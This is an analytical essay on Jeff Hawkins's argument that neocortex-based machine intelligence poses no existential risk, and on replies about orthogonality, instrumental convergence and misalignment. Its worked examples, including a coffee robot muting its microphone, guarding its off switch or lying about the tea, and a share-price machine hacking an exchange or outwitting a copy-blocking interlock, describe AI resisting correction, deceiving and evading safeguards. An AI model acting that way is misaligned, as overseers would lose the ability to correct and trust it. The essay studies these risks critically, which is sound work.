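# Jeff Hawkins's "The Terminator Is Not Coming" (Recode, 2015)

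## The 2015 essay and the theory of the brain behind it

"The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us." is an essay by the American engineer and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, which the technology news site Recode published on 2 March 2015. The title alludes to the 1984 film in which a military computer network, Skynet, attacks humanity. Hawkins argued that machines built on the principles of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, would not threaten human survival, because intelligence has no drives or goals of its own. The essay contributed to the debate over existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's future.

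In 1986 Hawkins entered the biophysics programme at Berkeley, which turned down his proposal for a doctorate on the theory of the neocortex. He went back to industry, founded Palm in 1992 and helped to create the PalmPilot, an early pocket computer that sold widely. He set out his theory of the brain in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. In 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to work out how the neocortex operates and build machines on the same principles. The Register's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) portrayed him as having staked his fortune and reputation on understanding the brain well enough to build them. Because he had a commercial interest in the safety of such machines, his premises are worth checking, though that interest does not show that they are false.

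### One learning method, and the rest of the brain

The central idea of *On Intelligence* is that the neocortex is an organ of prediction. It stores sequences of patterns from the senses and uses them to predict what will come next. Hawkins gave the example of a front door whose handle is moved a few centimetres while the owner is out. The owner would notice on reaching for it, without ever having thought about where the handle was, because the neocortex had predicted what the hand would feel and the prediction was wrong. On this view, what a person knows about doors, streets and other people is a world model, an internal representation that the brain can use to predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions.

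This changes what it means to call a machine intelligent. Alan Turing's test asks whether an observer can tell a machine's conversation from a person's, so it looks only at behaviour. Hawkins's standard is prediction instead. *New parallel programming language design* (2008), a computer science paper, draws this contrast in its summary of his model. A machine could meet his standard while acting nothing like a person. According to Montana State University's *Chapter 8*, a set of lecture notes on the last chapter of *On Intelligence*, Hawkins expected intelligent machines but not machines that act human.

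He also holds that the neocortex does all this by one general method. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that the regions of the neocortex look so alike because they perform the same basic operation. Whether a region handles sight or touch depends on what it connects to. Hawkins and Dubinsky extended the claim to language, art and engineering when they appeared on a podcast that Recode described in *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta* (2016). If the claim is true, engineers would have only one learning algorithm to find, and a machine that had it could learn almost anything.

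Hawkins calls everything outside the neocortex the old brain, and attributes to it drives and emotions such as hunger, fear, aggression and the sexual drive, as well as control of the body. He ranks the new brain above the old. On the same podcast, in June 2016, the interviewer Kara Swisher asked whether the human brain was getting better. Hawkins reframed the question as how people could embrace more of the new brain and shed more of the old, according to Numenta's forum post *Jeff and Donna on Recode Decode Podcast*. Neuroscientists dispute how cleanly the brain divides in this way, but Hawkins's view of safety depends on the division.

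Hawkins applied this anatomy directly to engineering. "You do not have to emulate the entire brain," he told the New York Times in 2018, but you do have to understand it and copy "the important parts" (quoted in *A major milestone for Numenta*, 2018). He had reached his conclusion about safety long before the 2015 essay. In *On Intelligence*, he wrote that intelligent machines would have no ambition or desire for wealth or recognition unless their designers took great pains to add them.

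### The alarm of 2014 and early 2015

By 2015 the audience had changed. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes as exploring the future of AI and the risks it may pose to civilisation. In October 2014 Elon Musk said at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". On 2 December the physicist Stephen Hawking said in a television interview, quoted by the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, that AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. In January 2015 Bill Gates said he did not understand why "some people are not concerned", a remark the NZ Herald repeated years later.

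One common reply was that the danger was far off. Marcus (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, granted that Musk and Hawking had a point, but put the danger many decades away and worried more about the power people were already giving automated systems. Hawkins could not use that reply, because he thought intelligent machines were close. That same December, at the SVForum iHuman conference in San Mateo, California, he said of the effort to reverse engineer the neocortex, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years," as 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) reported. He therefore had to explain why nobody should be alarmed. According to the trade paper EE Times, which the investor and fellow speaker Jurvetson (2014) quotes at length in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, he answered that artificial intelligence is not inherently dangerous,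 but the ability to self-replicate is.

Hawkins's forecast failed, as its five years ended in December 2019 without a machine of the kind he had promised. In October 2018 he had still described his team as well on the way to cracking the problem. Progress came instead from deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, which Hawkins had told The Register in 2014 could not deliver the generality that true machine intelligence needs. The missed date does not refute his safety argument, but the argument covers less than its title suggests, because its premises concern machines that work as the neocortex does, and the most capable systems of the following decade came from another tradition.

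About a week before the essay appeared, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence (Altman, 2015). He also suggested that creativity and human intelligence might emerge from a small number of algorithms with a lot of computing power, and he cited neocortex researchers who believe that one algorithm underlies all intelligence. Hawkins starts from the same premise. Altman took it as a reason to think the danger might arrive sooner than people expected, which was reasonable, because a single learning algorithm makes intelligent machines easier to build. But we can't infer from this what those machines will do, so Hawkins had to base his opposite conclusion on the claim about drives.

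Others made the same claim in January 2015, when the website Edge published nearly 200 short essays on machines that think. The evolutionary biologist Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, argued that self-interest belongs to things that want to reproduce. Steven Pinker wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

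### The argument step by step

The following reconstruction is based on Hawkins's talks, interviews and books from 2004 to 2021, not on the wording of the Recode essay. Hawkins uses "machine intelligence" to mean machines that learn a model of the world the way the neocortex does.

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world and to predict with it. In mammals this is the work of the neocortex.
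2. Drives and emotions, including the wish to survive and to dominate, come from the old brain, which evolution shaped for survival and reproduction.
3. Engineers can build a machine on neocortical principles without copying the old brain, and they have no good reason to copy it.
4. Such a machine will therefore have no wish to survive, multiply or rule unless somebody deliberately gives it one.
5. Self-replication is a separate capacity from intelligence, and an intelligent machine will not have it merely by being intelligent.
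6. Intelligence cannot run away by improving itself, because a machine has to acquire its knowledge by learning, and learning takes time.
7. Machine intelligence is therefore not in itself an existential risk.

Hawkins accepts that machines will come to exceed human abilities, that a thing which copies itself without limit is dangerous, and that somebody could in principle build a machine with humanlike drives. He denies that any of this follows from making a machine intelligent. His premises deal with a machine that has its own motives, one that multiplies, and one that suddenly outgrows its makers, but they leave out the case where people give a machine a goal and it pursues that goal in a way they did not intend. Hawkins took up this case, called goal misalignment, in his 2021 book.

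Premise 3 is both a forecast about engineers and a claim about brains. Hawkins pictures builders choosing among the brain's parts. "We don’t need to be true to evolutionary biology," he told the San Mateo audience. But builders who can leave out the old brain can also add something that does its job, and a customer who wants a machine to act on its own for weeks may well ask for it. The premise therefore also assumes that nobody with the means to add it will have a motive to, or that those who do add it will do so safely.

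Hawkins separates intelligence from self-replication, the one danger he singled out in 2014. A bacterium has almost no intelligence but can still kill a great many people because it copies itself. Copying with variation also leads to natural selection, which favours whatever spreads best and so produces things that behave as if they wanted to survive. On this view, nothing would produce self-interest without copying. According to a Siemens company blog's summary of a later talk, Hawkins again argued that intelligent machines do not evolve on their own and will not be able to self-replicate, so there will be no Skynet.

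That is plausible for a robot, which would need mines, factories and a supply of chips to build more robots. A program needs only permission to write to another computer, or a way to write without it, and computer viruses have copied themselves between machines for decades. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) cited the Recode essay only for the argument that people can simply turn off an AI that misbehaves. He answered that computer viruses are malevolent AI of very low capability, and that "just turn it off" is no practical remedy for them.

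Hawkins could accept the example as support for his own view. A virus is stupid, and it is dangerous because it spreads, which is what he had said all along. But an intelligent program with access to a network already has most of what it needs to copy itself, so the claim that intelligent machines "won't be able to" replicate looks too strong for software. The weaker claim, that a machine with no drives would have no reason to copy itself, still stands. But premise 5 then offers no independent protection, because it depends on premise 4, as does the off switch.

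### The objection to an intelligence explosion

Hawkins had a separate answer to Hawking's scenario of an AI that redesigns itself ever faster. This hypothetical runaway process, in which intelligent machines design ever more intelligent ones, is usually called an intelligence explosion. If it happened, even a machine that began harmless might change beyond recognition before anyone could react.

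He rejected the idea in 2008, when IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an engineers' association, asked several technologists about the "singularity", the popular term for the moment when such a process takes off. His first reason was a comparison with computers. If a computer could design computers faster than itself, progress would speed up until it met the physical limits on a computer's size and speed. Engineers would have reached those limits anyway, only somewhat later. His second reason, drawn from his theory of the brain, was that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, not just on the size of a brain or the quality of its algorithms. A machine, like a person, would have to be trained in each field to become an expert in it. He still expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, and thought this might happen quickly.

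The comparison with computers shows only that growth must stop somewhere, and few people who fear an intelligence explosion need it to go on forever. Yampolskiy replies to arguments of this kind that limits are no comfort if they lie above human capabilities, and the comparison doesn't show that they lie below. "Somewhat sooner" is also a significant concession when the worry is whether people will have time to respond.

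The argument from training is better, and Hawkins built on it in the chapter on existential risk in his 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*. He allowed that a machine might run a million times faster than a biological brain, but said it could not acquire new knowledge a million times faster. Engineers can give a machine the ability to learn a model of the world, but the machine must still learn the model, and to learn about the physical world it must wait for events to happen and experiments to finish. Richard Dawkins gave a related reason in his foreword to the book, writing that mastering chess or Go takes different faculties from coping with the complexity of the real world, where children know that liquids spill and paper can rip.

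This is a real constraint on the most extreme scenarios, in which a machine goes from ordinary competence to mastery of everything over a weekend. The constraint is weaker in fields like mathematics and programming, where a machine can learn by checking much of its own work at its own speed, without waiting for results from the outside world. And a machine would have to excel at programming to improve its successors.

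Another difficulty comes from Hawkins's own book. The Montana State notes on *On Intelligence* list speed, capacity and replicability among the features that could make intelligent machines so disruptive. A person who has spent twenty years learning medicine can pass that learning on only by teaching it slowly, while the owner of a trained machine can copy it in an afternoon. Training therefore delays the first expert machine much more than it delays later copies, and copies that learn different things in parallel might pool what they find. The machine need not replicate itself, because its makers would have strong commercial reasons to copy it.

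## The restatement in A Thousand Brains

Six years after the Recode essay, Hawkins restated his case in two chapters of *A Thousand Brains*. He describes the components of a machine built on neocortical principles in chapter 10 and argues in chapter 11 that it would pose no existential risk. Most of the new material concerns goals. Hawkins had long argued that a machine without drives would be harmless. Such a machine would also do nothing, so in the book he explains how he would give it goals.

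### The map and its destination

Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map. A map shows how to get from one place to another and what lies on the way. A pilgrim or an invading army can use it, but the map itself doesn't want to go anywhere. A world model, he argues, can likewise contain everything there is to know about winning a war without wanting to fight one. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a machine could model the world deeply and not care whether anyone turned it off or destroyed it. Fridman did not find this obvious, and suggested that a sense of its own mortality might help a machine reach its goals. Hawkins answered that nobody learns to want to live. He said evolution built that desire into animals, whether or not they are intelligent, and gave the hummingbird in his backyard as an example.

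The map analogy suits the neocortex's knowledge better than its planning, because a paper map does not look for routes. Hawkins imagines a conversation in which the old brain says it is hungry and wants food. The neocortex replies that two places nearby had food in the past, and that the way to one follows a river while the way to the other crosses an open field where tigers live. It reports this calmly, with no preference. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that raise the heart rate, and perhaps others, called neuromodulators, that in effect tell the neocortex to drop whatever it was just thinking. In this example, the neocortex searched for ways to meet a request and foresaw what each would involve, but it had no reason of its own to want food or avoid tigers.

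A machine needs something to supply those reasons. Hawkins imagines people sending a team of robots to Mars to build a habitat. For the robots to work rather than lie in the sun all day charging their batteries, their designers must build in specific mechanisms for motivation. The goals could be fixed, like hunger, or learned, like a society's idea of a successful life.

The largest change from Hawkins's earlier argument is that he now lists functions of the old brain that a machine needs. These are goals, built-in safety behaviours and basic movements, such as keeping a drone stable in flight. He still advises engineers to leave out most of the old brain, including fear, anger and ambition, and still claims that intelligence brings no drives with it. But the robots in his Mars example do have drives, because somebody installed them, so their safety depends on how well that person did the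 job.

Hawkins would build any goals on top of safety measures such as the first two of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. He leaves out the third law, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. This fits his view that machines don't need a desire to survive, although the owner of expensive robots on Mars might want them to protect themselves. Asimov wrote the laws for fiction, and many of his stories are about the laws going wrong. Hawkins grants that they do not necessarily apply to every kind of intelligent machine. He gives a more modest practical example, his car, which follows his pedals until it detects an obstacle he is about to hit, then overrides him and brakes.

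Automatic braking is a good safeguard because engineers could identify the danger in advance and fit a sensor to detect it. It is harder to design a safeguard against a danger that nobody has thought of. The example also shows that a safe machine may sometimes have to disobey. Hawkins accepted this when he spoke to Fridman. He said that intelligent machines will sometimes ignore commands, but only because people programmed them to, and never because they have developed purposes of their own. Engineers would then have to correctly specify when a machine should ignore commands, as well as what its goals should be.

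### Two improbabilities

Chapter 11 addresses goal misalignment directly, and Hawkins describes the worry fairly. He compares it to Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. He also cites the standard example of a machine that turns all the Earth's resources into paper clips. In both cases the trouble starts with an ordinary request, and the machine then treats the order to stop as an obstacle to carrying out that request.

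Hawkins replies that a machine would be an existential threat only if two improbable things both happened. First, the machine would have to accept one request and ignore all later ones. He asks why anyone would design such a thing, and compares it to a self-driving car that accepts a destination and then refuses to stop or go anywhere else, with its doors locked and its steering wheel, brake pedal and power button disconnected. Second, the machine would have to command enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. He takes this to mean controlling the vast majority of the world's communications, production and transport, which a rogue car could not do.

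The car example makes the first condition seem less plausible than it is. Hawkins asks why a designer would want a machine that ignores orders to stop, but in the worry he has just described, no designer wants this. The machine disobeys because it pursues its first goal so single-mindedly that it treats an interruption as failure. To answer that worry, Hawkins would have to show that engineers can reliably build a machine that drops its goal when told to, but he assumes they can. The assumption is reasonable for cars, because a brake pedal works whatever the navigation software is doing. A machine that plans its own actions for weeks and knows about its off switch is a harder case.

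The second condition is more substantial, since a machine with a bad goal and no power is only a nuisance. But Hawkins sets a very high threshold. A program that had copied itself to many computers might be hard to stop long before it controlled most of the world's transport. He also considers blackmail as a shortcut. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons could threaten to use them if anyone interfered, and one that controlled most of the internet could threaten to disrupt commerce. He answers that people already guard against blackmail by other people. No single person controls the whole internet, and launching a nuclear missile takes several people. "We need to be similarly careful with machines," he concludes.

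That is sensible advice, but it changes the argument. A rule that two people must turn two keys works because the second person may refuse. If governments gave both keys to copies of the same machine, the rule would protect nobody. So the second improbability depends on people's choices, and it shrinks each time somebody lets a machine run something important because that is cheaper.

Hawkins also answers the objection that indigenous peoples felt secure until foreigners arrived with better weapons, and that people today may be just as wrong to feel secure about machines they cannot imagine. He replies that the invaders acted from greed and a desire for fame and dominance, which he counts as old-brain drives, and that their technology only helped them. He adds that introduced diseases killed more people than the invaders did directly, so intelligence was not to blame for most of the deaths.

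The point about disease weakens the first half of Hawkins's reply. Bacteria killed people without greed or any wish to dominate, so the absence of hostile motives is not much protection. Hawkins would have to rely instead on his older distinction between intelligence and self-replication.

### The dangers he accepts

Hawkins does not think AI is safe in the ordinary sense, and he told Fridman that he was "totally worried" about it. In the book he mentions systems that track people, influence elections and spread propaganda, and he warns of intelligent weapons that an army could deploy by the tens of thousands because they need no supervision. He sets these dangers aside in chapter 11 because he thinks misuse would probably not kill everyone, and he considers only machines that decide for themselves to wipe out humanity. He proposes to address misuse through enforceable international agreements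 like those that govern chemical weapons. He opposes a ban on AI research, partly because he thinks humanity may need intelligent machines to survive.

Hawkins still fears self-replication more than anything else about machines. Fridman pointed out that factories that build robots could make a lot of money, so companies would be tempted to automate the whole process. Hawkins answered that society should regulate this, and that nobody in the next hundred years would build a factory that could make more factories, with its own supply chain and energy. He worried much more about engineered viruses, because a virus needs only a host to replicate.

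In the last part of the book, Hawkins sees false beliefs combined with primitive emotions as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. People still have their old-brain drives, but they now also have nuclear weapons and gene editing, which could let a few of them kill billions. They hold false beliefs because each person knows the world only through a model in the brain, and that model can be wrong.

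This danger is hard to separate from machine intelligence. In chapter 10, Hawkins imagines a machine that works inside living cells and handles proteins as easily as a person handles a coffee cup. He hopes it would repair damaged proteins. Even if intelligence is benign on its own, as he says, people with old brains will be using it, and a machine that understood proteins this well could help one of them design the kind of virus he fears most. It would not need motives of its own or the ability to copy itself.

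### The debate with Sam Harris

The writer Sam Harris challenged the argument on 9 July 2021 in *The Future of Intelligence*, an episode of his podcast Making Sense. Its listed topics include the "alignment problem", the distinction between reason and emotion, and "bad outcomes vs existential risk". According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about the conversation, Harris's main challenge was that people will build machines that think many times faster than they do, so fast that even the makers will not understand what is happening inside them. With that much complexity, he argued, there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger despite everyone's best efforts.

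Hawkins agreed that there was a risk but denied that it was existential, because the machines would have only the parts of a brain that people gave them. He said that "the people who are worried about existential threats don't understand what intelligence is", and that they confuse it with the way humans have treated animals and one another. An intelligent machine would be more like a smart computer. He said that people could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, and added, "But we don't do that." The blog post objects that this relies on cultural norms, which can disappear. A simpler objection is that carmakers do sell dangerous cars, usually by mistake, and goal misalignment requires only a mistake.

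Hawkins explained to Lex Fridman where he thought he and Harris disagreed. Harris had used the word "intuition", but Hawkins did not regard his own view as an intuition, because he was talking about something he understood and was building. An engineer who builds a computer knows that it will never add a register (a small store of data inside the processor) to its own hardware, whatever software it runs. Hawkins said he knew in the same way what a machine modelled on the neocortex could and could not do.

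Fridman replied with the example of Twitter's recommendation system. Its engineers could understand how it worked and still fail to foresee what it would do to society once millions of people used it. Hawkins conceded that he could not predict what people would do with intelligent machines, just as the pioneers of computing could not have predicted what people would do with computers. He insisted only that some things, including a machine turning against its makers, will not happen unless somebody makes them happen.

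Hawkins is right that speed and complexity do not by themselves produce a desire. But his confidence comes from knowing how the machine learns, while Harris was asking what happens inside it after it has learned. On Hawkins's own theory, a machine acquires nearly all its knowledge by learning, so its makers can understand the learning method completely and still have little idea what is in the model, or what plans it will produce for a goal they have set. That might not matter for a machine with no goals, but the machines in chapter 10 have them. Hawkins did tell Harris that he worried about the subject a lot, saying, "I don't want to do something stupid."

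### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, raised a different difficulty because it was trained on text and not based on the neocortex. In *AI will not destroy humanity*, an interview for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, Sima asked Hawkins whether ChatGPT was really AI. He said it was not, because chatbots know only the statistics of text and can only repeat what people have written, whereas people learn by moving and touching things. He expected such systems to become as ordinary as calculators, and said that Numenta had found ways to run them more cheaply. Asked about human survival, he named misinformation and warfare as risks, saw no "direct existential risk", and referred readers to his book.

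The book does not settle the matter for chatbots, however. It argues that machines with a neocortex-like model of the world are harmless until somebody gives them bad goals. If chatbots lack such a model, this argument does not cover them. Hawkins's separate argument is that chatbots will always be limited because they cannot move or interact with the world, but he counts virtual movement as movement. He told Fridman that a system exploring the internet by following links learns in the same basic way as a finger exploring a cup. A language model that can browse websites, run programs and respond to the results already does some of what he said chatbots could not do.

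Hawkins has since worked on building the alternative. In 2024 he created the non-profit Thousand Brains Project, and that December *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) presented its work as an "alternative, complementary" form of AI. The project's software, Monty, consists of copies of a single learning unit modelled on a column of the neocortex. Engineers can connect each unit to a camera, a touch sensor or a sensor that no animal has. In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, a 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Hawkins stressed that every column of the neocortex, as far as anyone knows, also sends out signals for movement. Those signals make the neocortex look even less like a map on a table, but they do not give it goals.

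In Life with Machines' *AI Isn't Intelligent*, an interview from around the same time, Hawkins dismisses deep learning as pattern matching and predicts that brain-like AI will eventually surpass human intelligence. He also hopes that machines will carry human knowledge into the future. He gave this as the reason for building them in the talk that Siemens summarised, and The Trajectory's *Jeff Hawkins*, an episode in a series about worthy successors to humanity, is subtitled "Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us". This hope is a little hard to reconcile with his theory that intelligence has no desires of its own. In a passage that Richard Dawkins quotes in the foreword to *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins asks whether the future should be driven by "intelligence and its desire to understand the world". If he means this literally, intelligence does come with at least one desire.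 He may only mean that people are curious, in which case someone would have to build curiosity into the machines.

The timetable has slipped again. In 2021 Hawkins told Fridman that building the machines would take a few years, "optimistically", not decades. In the winter of 2025–26 his colleague Viviane Clay wrote that Monty was nowhere near replacing anyone's job. Her forum post *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing* explains why the project gives its code away. She thinks that it is unrealistic to expect one well-meaning organisation to keep control of a powerful technology, and that openness will help people find its risks and develop defences. A participant in the same discussion reported that Hawkins had recently said in a short video that the project's principles might become the dominant form of AI.

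If they do, the policy of openness will make two of the book's safeguards harder to apply. Governments would struggle to enforce a treaty on software that anyone can download, and Hawkins's question about why "we" would design a machine that ignores orders is much less persuasive when "we" includes everybody. Clay acknowledges that people who want to do harm will find ways to do it, and she hopes for more advice from safety researchers as Monty improves. She discusses the dangers of malicious users and of power concentrated in a few hands, but not the danger of a machine that pursues the wrong goal by accident.

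## The replies on orthogonality and instrumental goals

No critic seems to have answered the Recode essay at length. Yampolskiy cited it only for the point about switching machines off. Critics instead answered the argument, which Hawkins shared with several other people, that a machine without human drives would have no reason to harm anyone.

The closest thing to a reply came out almost two months before the essay. In January 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It discussed the views of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought engineers would be unable for centuries to make machines humanlike enough to be malevolent, and the philosopher John Searle, who thought a machine without consciousness has no real motives. Like Hawkins, both assumed that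 a dangerous machine would need something like human hostility. MIRI disagreed, based on two claims about goals.

### Two claims about goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a highly intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

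Hawkins could accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis almost unchanged, since it implies that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to survive or to rule, though it also implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it is easy to give a machine a chosen goal. He suspects that it would be easier to build in the goal of calculating the decimals of pi than anything resembling human values. So the two sides agree about a machine with no goals, and their dispute is about what happens once somebody gives it one, as Hawkins himself would do with his robots on Mars.

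The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that capable systems with many different final goals will have the same instrumental goals, which they pursue as means to their final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this at a conference in 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks or anything else. His example was a chess robot. Being turned off would stop the robot from playing chess, which is very bad by its own standard of value, so it will act to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better, and to protect its goal from alteration, because a future version of itself that preferred draughts would neglect chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that his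 nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, while audience members had stood up at his lectures and shouted.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", an unfortunate word in a debate with Hawkins because it suggests evolved desires. Bostrom objected to the word at the time, pointing out that most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Hawkins's observation that evolution gave the hummingbird its desire to live is therefore true but beside the point. A machine could protect itself for the same kind of reason that people file taxes, to achieve another goal, without an evolved desire to do so.

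MIRI answered Pinker's remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something in the same way. It accepted the remark but replied that two machines with unrelated final goals may still go after the same resources. It quoted a reply to Brooks by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said that the worry was simply a machine's "ability to make high-quality decisions". Russell's reply also says that when an outcome depends on many variables and a machine's objective mentions only some of them, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective limits them. For example, a driverless taxi scored only on journey time would drive as fast as it could, regardless of how its passengers felt.

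MIRI's own example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its faulty software made millions of trades in 45 minutes. The software had neither malice nor instrumental goals, so the case shows only that a machine can do great harm by efficiently doing the wrong thing, which Hawkins never denied. It would take a different argument to show that a machine would also resist correction.

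### The coffee robot

Russell's best-known version of that argument concerns a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if it places no value on its own existence. By the same reasoning, it has a reason to resist a change of orders, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose the robot predicts the result of each plan and picks the plan with the highest expected score. It scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for anything else. On its way to the kitchen, it predicts a 30 per cent chance that its owner will ask for tea instead, and it predicts that hearing this request would change its goal to tea. It succeeds with coffee 95 per cent of the time and with tea only half the time. It could also mute its microphone, but it would then miss a few useful warnings and succeed with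 coffee only 90 per cent of the time.

If the robot keeps listening, it delivers coffee only when no new order comes, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665. If it mutes the microphone, its expected score is 0.90. It therefore does so, although nobody programmed it to ignore people. But if the chance of a new order were below about 5 per cent, missed warnings would lower the score more than the risk of an order for tea would, and the robot would keep listening.

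Hawkins asked why anyone would design a machine that accepts one request and ignores the rest. Nobody in this example designed one on purpose, but the designer can fix the score so that the robot earns 1 for carrying out its owner's latest order. Listening now earns 0.7 × 0.95 for coffee plus 0.3 × 0.5 for tea, or 0.815. Muting earns only 0.7 × 0.90, or 0.63, because the robot sometimes brings coffee to an owner who has asked for tea, so the robot listens. If pressing the off switch also counts as an order, the robot has no reason to guard the switch.

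| What the score counts | Keep listening | Mute the microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee delivered | 0.665 | 0.90 |
| Latest order the owner gave | 0.815 | 0.63 |
| Latest order the microphone recorded | 0.815 | 0.90 |

The last row shows how easily the repair can fail. Code that detects what the owner has ordered is hard to write, so a programmer might settle for detecting what the microphone has recorded. With the microphone off, coffee remains the latest order on record, and muting again scores best. Even when scored correctly, the robot can raise its expected score from 0.815 to 0.95 by telling its owner that there is no tea in the house, if the owner believes it and sticks with coffee. The score also doesn't specify whose orders count or what the robot may break on its way to the kitchen.

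A designer can make a machine that takes new orders, as Hawkins says, but his critics are right that this won't happen by default. How much to worry depends on how hard it is to specify the correct objective, and then on whether the machine ends up pursuing it.

### Byrnes and the Judge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, addressed both questions in a 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains*. He is a sympathetic critic who credits Hawkins with first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to general AI, and he accepts most of the theory. He thinks Hawkins draws the line between old and new brain in the wrong place but is right in spirit that a general learning algorithm accounts for most of intelligence and other parts of the brain steer it. He also agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. Yet he concludes that machines of this kind could cause accidents as bad as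 human extinction unless people first learn to control them, as Enrico Fermi worked out control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor.

Byrnes begins by redrawing Hawkins's story of the old brain vetoing a route past the tigers as a diagram with two boxes. One box is a world model that proposes plans, and the other, which he calls the Judge, scores them. He then asks what code goes in the Judge. He rules out another intelligent machine that understands the world, because it would need motives of its own and the designers would face the same problem again. He therefore assumes a fairly simple program that people write by hand.

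A simple Judge has trouble with complicated plans. Byrnes gives the example of a robot building a colony on Mars. The robot needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, but none is available. The Judge has to score the robot's ideas for getting some, but it has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes's solution is for the Judge to pass value backwards, starting from a high score for the colony. When the world model produces a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to a colony, the Judge stores a high score for the pattern of activity that stands for "oxygen machine", and in time for the patterns that stand for "gear" and "lubricant" too. It ends up with a long list of scores for patterns it cannot interpret.

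This can go wrong in two places. One is the Judge's program, which may score the wrong thing. Byrnes calls this outer misalignment. He imagines a company run by a machine whose Judge rewards only a higher share price, because the shareholders' lawyers insist on it. For a year or two the machine makes good business decisions. As it learns more, it finds that it could score far better by hacking the stock exchange, and best of all if nobody were left to fix the computers afterwards. Byrnes argues that any program simple enough to go in the Judge will only approximate what people want, even if its goal is less obviously foolish than this one.

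The stored scores can also drift away from the scores the Judge would give if it saw the results. Byrnes calls this inner misalignment, and his example is Hawkins, who describes in *A Thousand Brains* how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and is in favour of it. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan to defeat his own motivation system and see no danger in giving machines something similar.

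The example is clever but proves less than it seems to. Byrnes does not believe that the neocortex has motives of its own. When a reader of the review raised the idea, he answered that wanting to eat sweets and wanting to be someone children look up to are the same kind of desire, and that both ultimately depend on instincts outside the cortex. On that account, Hawkins still acts on his old brain's rewards, and decades of learning from some of them have led him to resist others. This is still a problem for engineers, who could choose each reward sensibly and fail to foresee what goals the machine will have after years of learning.

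Hawkins would add safeguards, and Byrnes agrees that people should. His example is a module that blocks the machine from copying its own code. Such a module would be simple, for the same reason that the Judge is simple. If the machine had any motive to copy itself, it would treat the module as an obstacle, and it would be far cleverer than the module. Byrnes expects interlocks like this to be most useful early on, while the machine is still learning. Later, the machine would have to want the interlock to work, which returns the designers to the problem of the Judge. The alternative is a barrier that no intelligence can break. Byrnes recommends, only half joking, a proposal by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and colleagues that involves nested airtight boxes, Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio signals) and laser tripwires.

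The review's premise that the Judge must be stupid is open to doubt. A reader suggested that the Judge could be a complicated neural network, trained by people to recognise good and bad plans, with no need for motives. Byrnes accepted that this might work, but wondered what examples they would train it on. If it does work, the worst of the share-price problem might go away. The difficulty would then be finding examples that cover situations nobody has met yet.

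Another reader asked a question that Hawkins would probably have asked too: why not leave out the Judge and build an intelligent tool with no goals at all? Byrnes had once liked this idea, and gave three reasons for liking it less. He had come to think such a tool would be less reliably safe than he first believed. People also want robots that do things, and not everyone will agree to go without them. His main reason was that he suspected hard thinking itself needs rewards. To solve a difficult problem, a mind has to break it into parts, notice which lines of thought are productive and drop the others, and he doubted that a system could learn to do this from prediction alone. If he is right, a system without goals would also be rather bad at science, and the intelligence Hawkins hopes for would require some of the motivation he wants to leave out.

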